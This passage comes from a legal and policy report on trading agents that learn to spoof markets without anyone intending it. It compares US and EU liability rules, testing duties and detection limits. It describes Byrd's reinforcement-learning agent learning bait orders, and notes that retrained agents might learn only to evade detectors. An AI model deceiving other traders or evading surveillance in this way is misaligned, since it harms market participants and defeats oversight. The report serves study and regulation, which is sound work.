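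A 2021 French ruling involving the energy trader Vitol supports this reading. According to *Market manipulation prohibition under REMIT*, France's highest administrative court confirmed that a likelihood of misleading signals is enough. But REMIT is the EU's parallel regulation for wholesale energy, so the ruling doesn't settle the question for financial markets.

A firm can defend itself by showing both that it had legitimate reasons and that it followed a market practice that a national regulator has formally accepted. A regulator is unlikely to accept spoofing. Intent still matters for criminal punishment, because a separate EU directive requires member states to criminalize serious manipulation when it is intentional.

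Gaps remain even under this broader definition. *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation* (Azzutti, 2024), a legal dissertation that uses deep RL as its case study, finds the EU's prohibitions too uncertain, and its liability and enforcement rules too fragmented, to deter misconduct by AI traders. It also finds a lack of supervision across markets, so spoofing across exchanges could go unnoticed. Its proposed remedies include EU-wide surveillance and rules that cover trading AI from design through deployment, with stricter requirements for riskier systems.

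### The duty to test

The EU technical standard RTS 6 also requires firms to use testing methods which ensure that an algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner". It is therefore a poor defence for a firm to say that nobody intended what its agent did, because that gives a regulator reason to ask whether the tests were adequate.

Firms must also test their algorithms in an environment separate from live trading, set limits on orders before deployment, and validate the algorithms every year. They must use automated surveillance to check for manipulation, normally with alerts by the start of the next trading day.

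A firm could meet the requirement for a separate test environment and still miss learned spoofing. If the tests replayed recorded orders, the firm could see the agent's bait orders in the message log but couldn't tell whether they would move prices. An agent that kept learning after deployment might also start spoofing only after the tests were over.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) partly addresses continued learning. It advises firms to consider retesting after changes such as retraining a machine-learning component, and warns that small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change. Firms should also be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. But an agent like Byrd's changes its table after every step of training. If it kept learning in the live market, the firm would have to decide how many small updates required a new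 test. The briefing isn't binding, and ESMA notes that the EU's AI Act does not currently classify algorithmic trading as a high-risk use.

After leaving the EU, the UK kept versions of both the Market Abuse Regulation and RTS 6, including the testing duties. In a 2025 review described by the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that firms' governance of algorithmic trading had generally improved since 2018 but still varied in quality. In 2026, the FCA found weaknesses in algorithm testing at individual wholesale banks, according to Grant Thornton's *Your guide to this week in regulation*.

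The FCA has also been changing its rulebook. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* describes a proposal to move the technical standard for trading venues into the FCA's handbook, with a final policy due in the first half of 2027. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA Handbook Notice 142* reports new provisions that specify which breaches of the market abuse rules private parties cannot sue over. Traders misled by such breaches would have to rely on the regulator or find another legal claim. The FCA's *Handbook Notice 143* (2026) also lists a new market abuse instrument for cryptoassets.

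### The same agent under both regimes

Suppose the firm trains its agent in a simulator, checks its profits and position limits, sees no warning, and deploys it on one US and one EU futures exchange. On each exchange, the agent buys 10 contracts, posts a bid for 300, sells its 10 and cancels the bid. It does this several hundred times before anyone notices. The table gives the firm's likely legal position under each rule.

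| Rule | What the authority must show | Before any warning | If the firm ignores a credible alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| US spoofing ban | Intent to cancel | Probably no violation | Uncertain |
| US closing-period rule | At least recklessness | Violation only if deployment was reckless | Strong case for bait posted during the close |
| US duty to supervise | Poor supervision by a registered firm | Depends on the firm's monitoring | Strong case |
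| EU manipulation ban | Orders likely to mislead | Probably a violation | Probably a violation, with a heavier penalty likely |
| EU testing and surveillance duties | Inadequate tests, monitoring or follow-up | Depends on the firm's procedures | Strong case |

Under the definition the CFTC uses, deploying the agent was reckless only if it departed so far from ordinary care that it is hard to believe the firm was unaware of what it was doing. Byrd published the spoofing experiment in 2022, so a firm that trains an RL trader without checking for spoofing is arguably careless, but carelessness alone is not recklessness. A firm that had tested its agent in good faith would probably not be reckless, although the argument for recklessness would become stronger if more firms knew about the risk and tested for it.

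In the EU, the firm would probably dispute whether the bids were misleading, since anyone could have traded with them while they were in the book. Several hundred repetitions of the same sequence would be strong evidence against the firm. A regulator could also ask why the firm's surveillance had missed them.

### What changes after an alert

An alert doesn't prove that the agent is spoofing. Nandi and colleagues found that a detector can also flag a legitimate market maker. The firm can learn more by reading the agent's messages and checking whether it usually cancels large bids immediately after selling.

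If the firm confirms the pattern and leaves the agent running, it is knowingly sending bids through a program that will probably cancel them. A US prosecutor could argue that this amounts to intent. The firm could reply that it wanted the profit and merely accepted the cancellations. The 2013 guidance rules out recklessness as a basis for liability but doesn't settle whether this kind of knowledge is enough.

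If the firm ignores the alert, recklessness is easier to prove than intent and might support a case under the US rules against manipulation by fraud or deception. Lawyers at Clifford Chance argue that courts have sometimes accepted recklessness in such cases but have consistently required specific intent for genuine open-market trading. A pump-and-dump carried out through real purchases, like the one Mizuta's program found, may therefore be harder to punish than bait orders, which are closer to deception.

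The spoofing ban therefore gives US firms a reason not to look for spoofing, because a firm that never looks is less likely to know about it. The duty to supervise reduces this incentive for registered firms.

EU firms can less easily remain ignorant of what their agents are doing. RTS 6 requires monitoring staff to report potential violations to the compliance department, which must assess them and take appropriate action. It also requires firms to be able to cancel all their open orders immediately. Under the Market Abuse Regulation, firms that professionally arrange or execute trades must notify the regulator without delay once they reasonably suspect market abuse. If a firm retrained its agent to avoid alerts, it would also need to check how the agent affects other traders, because the agent might only have learned to evade the detector.

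### Should firms be liable for the conduct itself?

A conduct-based rule would make a firm liable for what its agent did, whether or not anyone intended it. Azzutti proposes moving toward such a rule with a "harm-centric" definition of manipulation and separate layers of criminal and administrative liability.

The main argument for liability without proof of intent is deterrence. If having to prove intent made a fine ten times less likely, the fine would have to be ten times as large to offset the same expected gain. A firm could then do better with a learning agent than with a human who placed identical orders, only because the agent left less evidence of intent. The firm is also best placed to prevent the harm, because it controls the agent's reward and the market it trains in, while the traders the agent misleads see only anonymous orders.

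The main objection is that such a rule would catch ordinary market making, in which traders cancel most of their orders. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Provides Guidance on Disruptive Practices (with Mocek Comment)* calls even the US definition overbroad because traders probably cancel most bids and offers. The futures industry association FIA told the CFTC that some traders post larger orders than they need, to be sure of filling a hedge, and then cancel the rest.

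If market makers risked a fine whenever they cancelled a large order that had moved the price, they would probably post smaller orders or widen their spreads, which could make spoofing more attractive.

The EU's approach avoids the crudest version of this problem. An annex to *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), the original text of the Market Abuse Regulation, lists indicators that authorities must consider but that do not necessarily amount to manipulation by themselves. One is the extent to which orders change the visible book and are withdrawn before they trade.

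Deciding what makes an order misleading is harder. An honest market maker and a spoofer can post the same large bid and cancel it equally fast, but only the spoofer's bid gives false information about demand. Honest bids can also cost other traders money, so judging orders by the harm they cause wouldn't separate the two. Even a rule that doesn't require proof of intent would therefore have to consider the order's purpose.

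Investigators could examine that purpose in a learning agent without asking what anyone at the firm was thinking. They could retrain a copy in a simulator where other traders don't react to large bids, and check whether it still chooses to post them. The retraining is needed because an agent with a fixed policy would keep posting the bids even if they no longer worked.

The result would depend on how realistic the simulator was, and some honest traders might also change their orders if nobody reacted to them. It would therefore work better as evidence alongside the agent's live trading than as a complete legal test. A regulator could use both to recover profits and impose administrative fines without proving intent, and reserve criminal penalties for people who meant to spoof or knowingly let an agent keep doing it.

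## Whether learned manipulation has appeared in live markets

No court or regulator appears to have publicly confirmed that a trading program learned to manipulate a live market without anyone planning it. In the best-known spoofing cases, people designed the scheme or placed the orders themselves. But few firms seem to have given a learning program enough freedom to discover spoofing, and outsiders would struggle to recognize a case. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that firms have the problem under control.

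### What a confirmed case would need

Investigators would have to establish four facts, and most of the evidence would be inside the firm.

| What they would have to show | Evidence | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| A program was trading live with a policy it had learned | The deployed program and its training history | The firm |
| Its orders fit a manipulative pattern | Order records that identify the account | The firm, the exchange and regulators |
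| No one programmed the pattern or knowingly chose it | The reward, the available actions, the code and staff messages | The firm |
| The orders changed what other traders did | A comparison with the same market without the orders | Usually no one |

If staff deployed an agent after noticing that it spoofed, the manipulation would be deliberate even though no one had programmed it.

Nobody can rerun a real trading day without the agent's orders, but an agent that is still exploring produces data close to an experiment's. It places some orders at random, so they are unrelated to news about the asset. If the firm's logs identify the random actions, investigators could compare price changes after random large bids with those after the agent randomly did nothing. Suppose price changes over the next second have a standard deviation of one tick, and a large bid adds a tenth of a tick to the average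 change. With about 1,600 random bids and 1,600 random pauses, investigators would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A firm that turned off exploration before live trading would have no random actions to compare.

### The people behind the known cases

In 2015, a US jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia in the first criminal trial under the 2010 spoofing ban. According to the appeals court in *United States v. Coscia* (2017), Coscia had hired a programmer to write two trading programs, and the programmer testified that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy". The programs cancelled their large orders after a fraction of a second, or sooner if part of a large order or all of a small one filled. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of his small orders filled, compared with 0.08% of his large ones.

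An agent like Byrd's might produce similar fill rates, but no programmer could testify that the large orders were meant as decoys.

Humans were even more directly involved in the spoofing that led to JPMorgan's $920 million settlement in 2020. The CFTC found that traders at the bank, including the heads of two trading desks, had placed hundreds of thousands of orders they intended to cancel.

These cases show that people spoof, but they can't show how often programs learn to spoof. US prosecutors need evidence of intent, so they are more likely to bring cases in which someone explained the plan to a programmer or a colleague. They might drop a case of learned spoofing for lack of such evidence, and the public might never hear about it. An EU regulator could punish the same orders without proving intent, but it would have less reason to find out how the algorithm came to place them. Its published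 decision might therefore describe learned spoofing as ordinary spoofing.

### How far firms let programs learn to trade

The most direct evidence of what firms use comes from a 2022 investigation by the Dutch regulator, the AFM, described in *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*. The AFM surveyed several high-frequency trading firms and then interviewed them about their answers. Machine learning was common in their trading algorithms, but the AFM found no reinforcement learning. Some firms said they might start using it in the near future. The AFM cautions that the sample does not represent high-frequency trading in general.

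The algorithms the AFM found work in two steps, according to its *Market Watch 8*. A machine-learning model predicts a price from the order book, and the algorithm uses that prediction to decide whether to trade. For example, the model might predict a price of 101.05 when the best ask is 101.03, and the algorithm might follow a rule to buy whenever the predicted price exceeds the best ask by more than one cent. The model is trained to make accurate predictions, not trading profits, so it has no opportunity to learn that placing a fake bid can be profitable. A spoofer could still mislead it, since its predictions depend on the order book. The AFM lists vulnerability to manipulation as one of the two main risks of these algorithms, along with the difficulty of explaining their decisions.

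A survey about reinforcement learning could miss other ways of learning from profit. Suppose a firm writes an algorithm by hand, with adjustable settings for the size of its orders, their distance from the best price and the time before cancellation. It tries hundreds of combinations in the live market and keeps the one that earns the most. If placing large orders and quickly canceling them earns the most, the firm will end up with something like a spoofer, for much the same reason that Byrd's agent did. Yet it could truthfully tell a regulator that it doesn't use reinforcement learning. Similarly, the AFM found that a firm might say it doesn't use machine learning in trading even though its algorithms rely on a machine-learning model's output.

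More recent evidence is broader but less specific:

- **United Kingdom, 2025:** The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) concludes that autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be in widespread production. Firms were experimenting with them, but where they had deployed neural networks, these mostly worked within rules and with human involvement.
- **Industry, February 2026:** FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), from a standards body for financial markets, describes the use of more advanced AI in these markets as "relatively nascent".
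- **Netherlands, April 2026:** In the survey for the AFM's *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (2026), 72% of proprietary traders, which trade with their own money, used AI or planned to within a year. The figure covers AI of any kind. Regulation Tomorrow's *Use of AI by asset managers* (2026) adds that, according to the AFM, the use of self-learning algorithms and other AI is increasing.

None of these sources gives the number of reinforcement-learning agents that place their own orders in live markets. The AFM's 2022 investigation came closest, but it is now four years old.

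Firms have had reasons unrelated to spoofing to hold back from using autonomous trading models. The Bank of England explains that such a model needs far more good data than a price predictor and may behave unexpectedly in market conditions it hasn't encountered. This could lead to large losses. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, attributed firms' caution about neural networks in trading to performance and regulatory risks, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE speech monsters in the deep* (2024). Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports that Hall also warned heads of trading that they would be responsible if anything went wrong.

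### What officials have observed and what they fear

Officials have mostly discussed market manipulation by AI as a possibility. The Bank of England warned in 2025 that collusion or other manipulation might emerge "without the human manager's intention or awareness". It also said a model might learn that it profits from market stress and act to make stress more likely. The Bank described these as scenarios for more autonomous models, and its report gives no example of either.

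Hall returned to the subject in November 2026, saying that autonomous agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The AFM likewise intends its exploratory study, *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), to open a debate, and says that further research is needed.

In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that AI agents could cause a "market meltdown". According to The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026), she was worried that many agents might react identically to the same signal, which they could do without misleading anyone. The OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, covers the same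 warning. It was included because such agents could plausibly cause harm, so it is not evidence that any had.

Nikhil Rathi, who heads the FCA, went further in October 2026, saying that AI had already magnified the risk of market abuse, according to Investment Week's *Risks put on ‘steroids’ by unprecedented pace of tech and AI development* (2026). But a higher risk doesn't show that learned manipulation has occurred, and people can also use AI to manipulate markets deliberately. In *AI expert warns of algo-based market manipulation*, Michael Wellman, who co-wrote several of the spoofing simulations, predicts "intentional manipulation enhanced by AI".

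Officials have mainly reported observing how far firms have adopted AI. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to a UK parliamentary committee, Breeden (2026) wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that posed a systemic risk, but that the risks could grow rapidly. This doesn't rule out learned spoofing, because an agent could cheat other traders in one futures contract without threatening the financial system. She also wrote that the Bank of England is working on simulations of AI trading agents, but to study herding.

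The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) refers to real incidents that showed how difficult AI agents are to control. Its summary connects these incidents with cyber and operational risks, not with market manipulation.

ESMA's 2026 briefing tells firms how to test and supervise algorithms. In the US, CFTC chairman Michael Selig has said that the agency is building AI to police markets (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*). Davis (2026) reports in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* that agencies are using AI to monitor exposures and communications. Monitoring communications may help catch traders who discuss a scheme, but a trading agent like Byrd's could manipulate a market without any such discussion.

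### Why a live case would be hard to recognize

Outside researchers have only anonymous order records, so they can see a large bid appear and disappear but cannot tell whether the same trader sold in between.

Fabre and Challet used anonymous records of individual Bitcoin and Ether orders on Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. For each large order, they used their neural network's forecast of the price one second later to calculate how much a trader would expect to gain by using the order as bait. The calculation includes the benefit to a small genuine order on the other side, trading fees and the loss if the bait fills.

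The paper's finding that 31% of large orders could have spoofed the market therefore measures the opportunity for spoofing. The test probably covers 4–7 December 2022. The abstract gives the year as 2024, but the paper dates its data to the first week of December 2022.

To show that an order was bait, an investigator would also need to find the genuine order it was supposed to help. Fabre and Challet point out that a market maker may have posted that order before deciding to manipulate the price, so the two may not appear together in the records. The genuine order could even be in a different market. In their model, large Bitcoin orders affected the expected price of Ether much more clearly than Ether orders affected Bitcoin, so a spoofer could post bait in the Bitcoin market and trade Ether.

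Researchers also lack confirmed examples of manipulation for training detectors. Lin and Yang (2025), in *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning*, inserted artificial spoofing into one day of Nasdaq data for Cisco, Tesla and Intel. Their best detector found 95% of the spoofing, but only 40% of its alerts were correct. If spoofing were ten times rarer in a real market, and the detector's detection and false-positive rates stayed the same, about 6% of its alerts would be correct.

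Lin and Yang chose a day with no reported manipulation, but some spoofing may have gone unreported. A detector trained on spoof orders as examples of normal trading could learn not to flag them.

Exchanges and regulators have better data, because they can link orders to accounts. They could spot an account that repeatedly buys, posts large bids, sells and then cancels the bids. But they couldn't tell from the orders whether a person, a hand-written program or a learning agent had chosen them. Byrd's detector, for example, gave high scores to both the hand-written spoofing policy and the learning agent, which is encouraging for surveillance but doesn't distinguish between the two.

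Even a trading firm's own records might not show whether its model has learned to manipulate the market. To explain reinforcement learning, the AFM describes a hypothetical market maker whose model has learned that posting a buy order at the fifth-best price contributed most to past profits. Those orders might have been profitable because they often filled at low prices, or because they seldom filled but encouraged other traders to buy. The learned value would be high in either case, so the firm would have to compare the orders' fills with its later sales to find out why.

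### Prevented, unseen or not yet tried?

Firms' testing and surveillance may be catching manipulative agents before they do harm. EU and UK rules require both, and the AFM, the Dutch markets regulator, expects firms to be able to explain why their algorithms sent particular orders. It has also said it would request validation reports on trading algorithms from some investment firms and banks. Crude spoofing by a learning agent would probably trigger the alerts firms already use to detect human spoofers.

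But there is little public evidence of learning agents failing such tests, and we would expect more if the tests were the main explanation. Firms may keep those failures private. Tests that only replay recorded orders could also miss manipulation. As the number of agents grows, people will be able to check less of what the agents do. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* quotes Breeden as saying that relying on a human to oversee every action by an agent is "unlikely to be realistic".

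Learned manipulation may also have occurred without anyone recognizing it. This seems most plausible on cryptocurrency exchanges, where Fabre and Challet say weak regulation and a lack of surveillance leave room for manipulation. A small trader there could deploy a learning agent without the tests that a regulated firm has to carry out. But the difficulty of detecting cases isn't evidence that there are any, and a lack of reported cases could never disprove this explanation.

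The simplest explanation is that few firms have deployed a program that could learn to manipulate. It fits the AFM's 2022 findings and the Bank of England's 2025 findings, whereas the other two explanations rely mostly on evidence that nobody has published. It is less convincing for late 2026, because adoption has been growing and no one has published a more recent count.

The absence of public cases is only weak evidence that learned manipulation has not occurred, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose that 20 firms each run a learning agent for three years, and that each agent has a 10% chance of manipulating the market in any given year. Counting each year of manipulation by one agent as a case, that would produce six cases on average. If investigators had a 5% chance of confirming and publishing each case, there would be a 74% chance that none became public. If they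 had an 80% chance, the probability that none became public would be below 1%. The true chance of confirming and publishing a case is probably much closer to 5% than to 80%, since investigators would have to notice the orders, obtain the firm's training records and publish what they found.

Records of near misses would help to distinguish between the three explanations. The Bank of England has said it will be important to understand where AI has led to incidents or near misses, and it lists incident reporting as a possible future source of information. If firms reported every agent that spoofed in a test, how many agents they had tested, and whether the simulated traders reacted to waiting orders, regulators could estimate how often training produces spoofing. Many failed tests would suggest that testing was preventing real cases. If firms reported no failures, that would be reassuring only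 if they had tested many agents in markets where spoofing could work.
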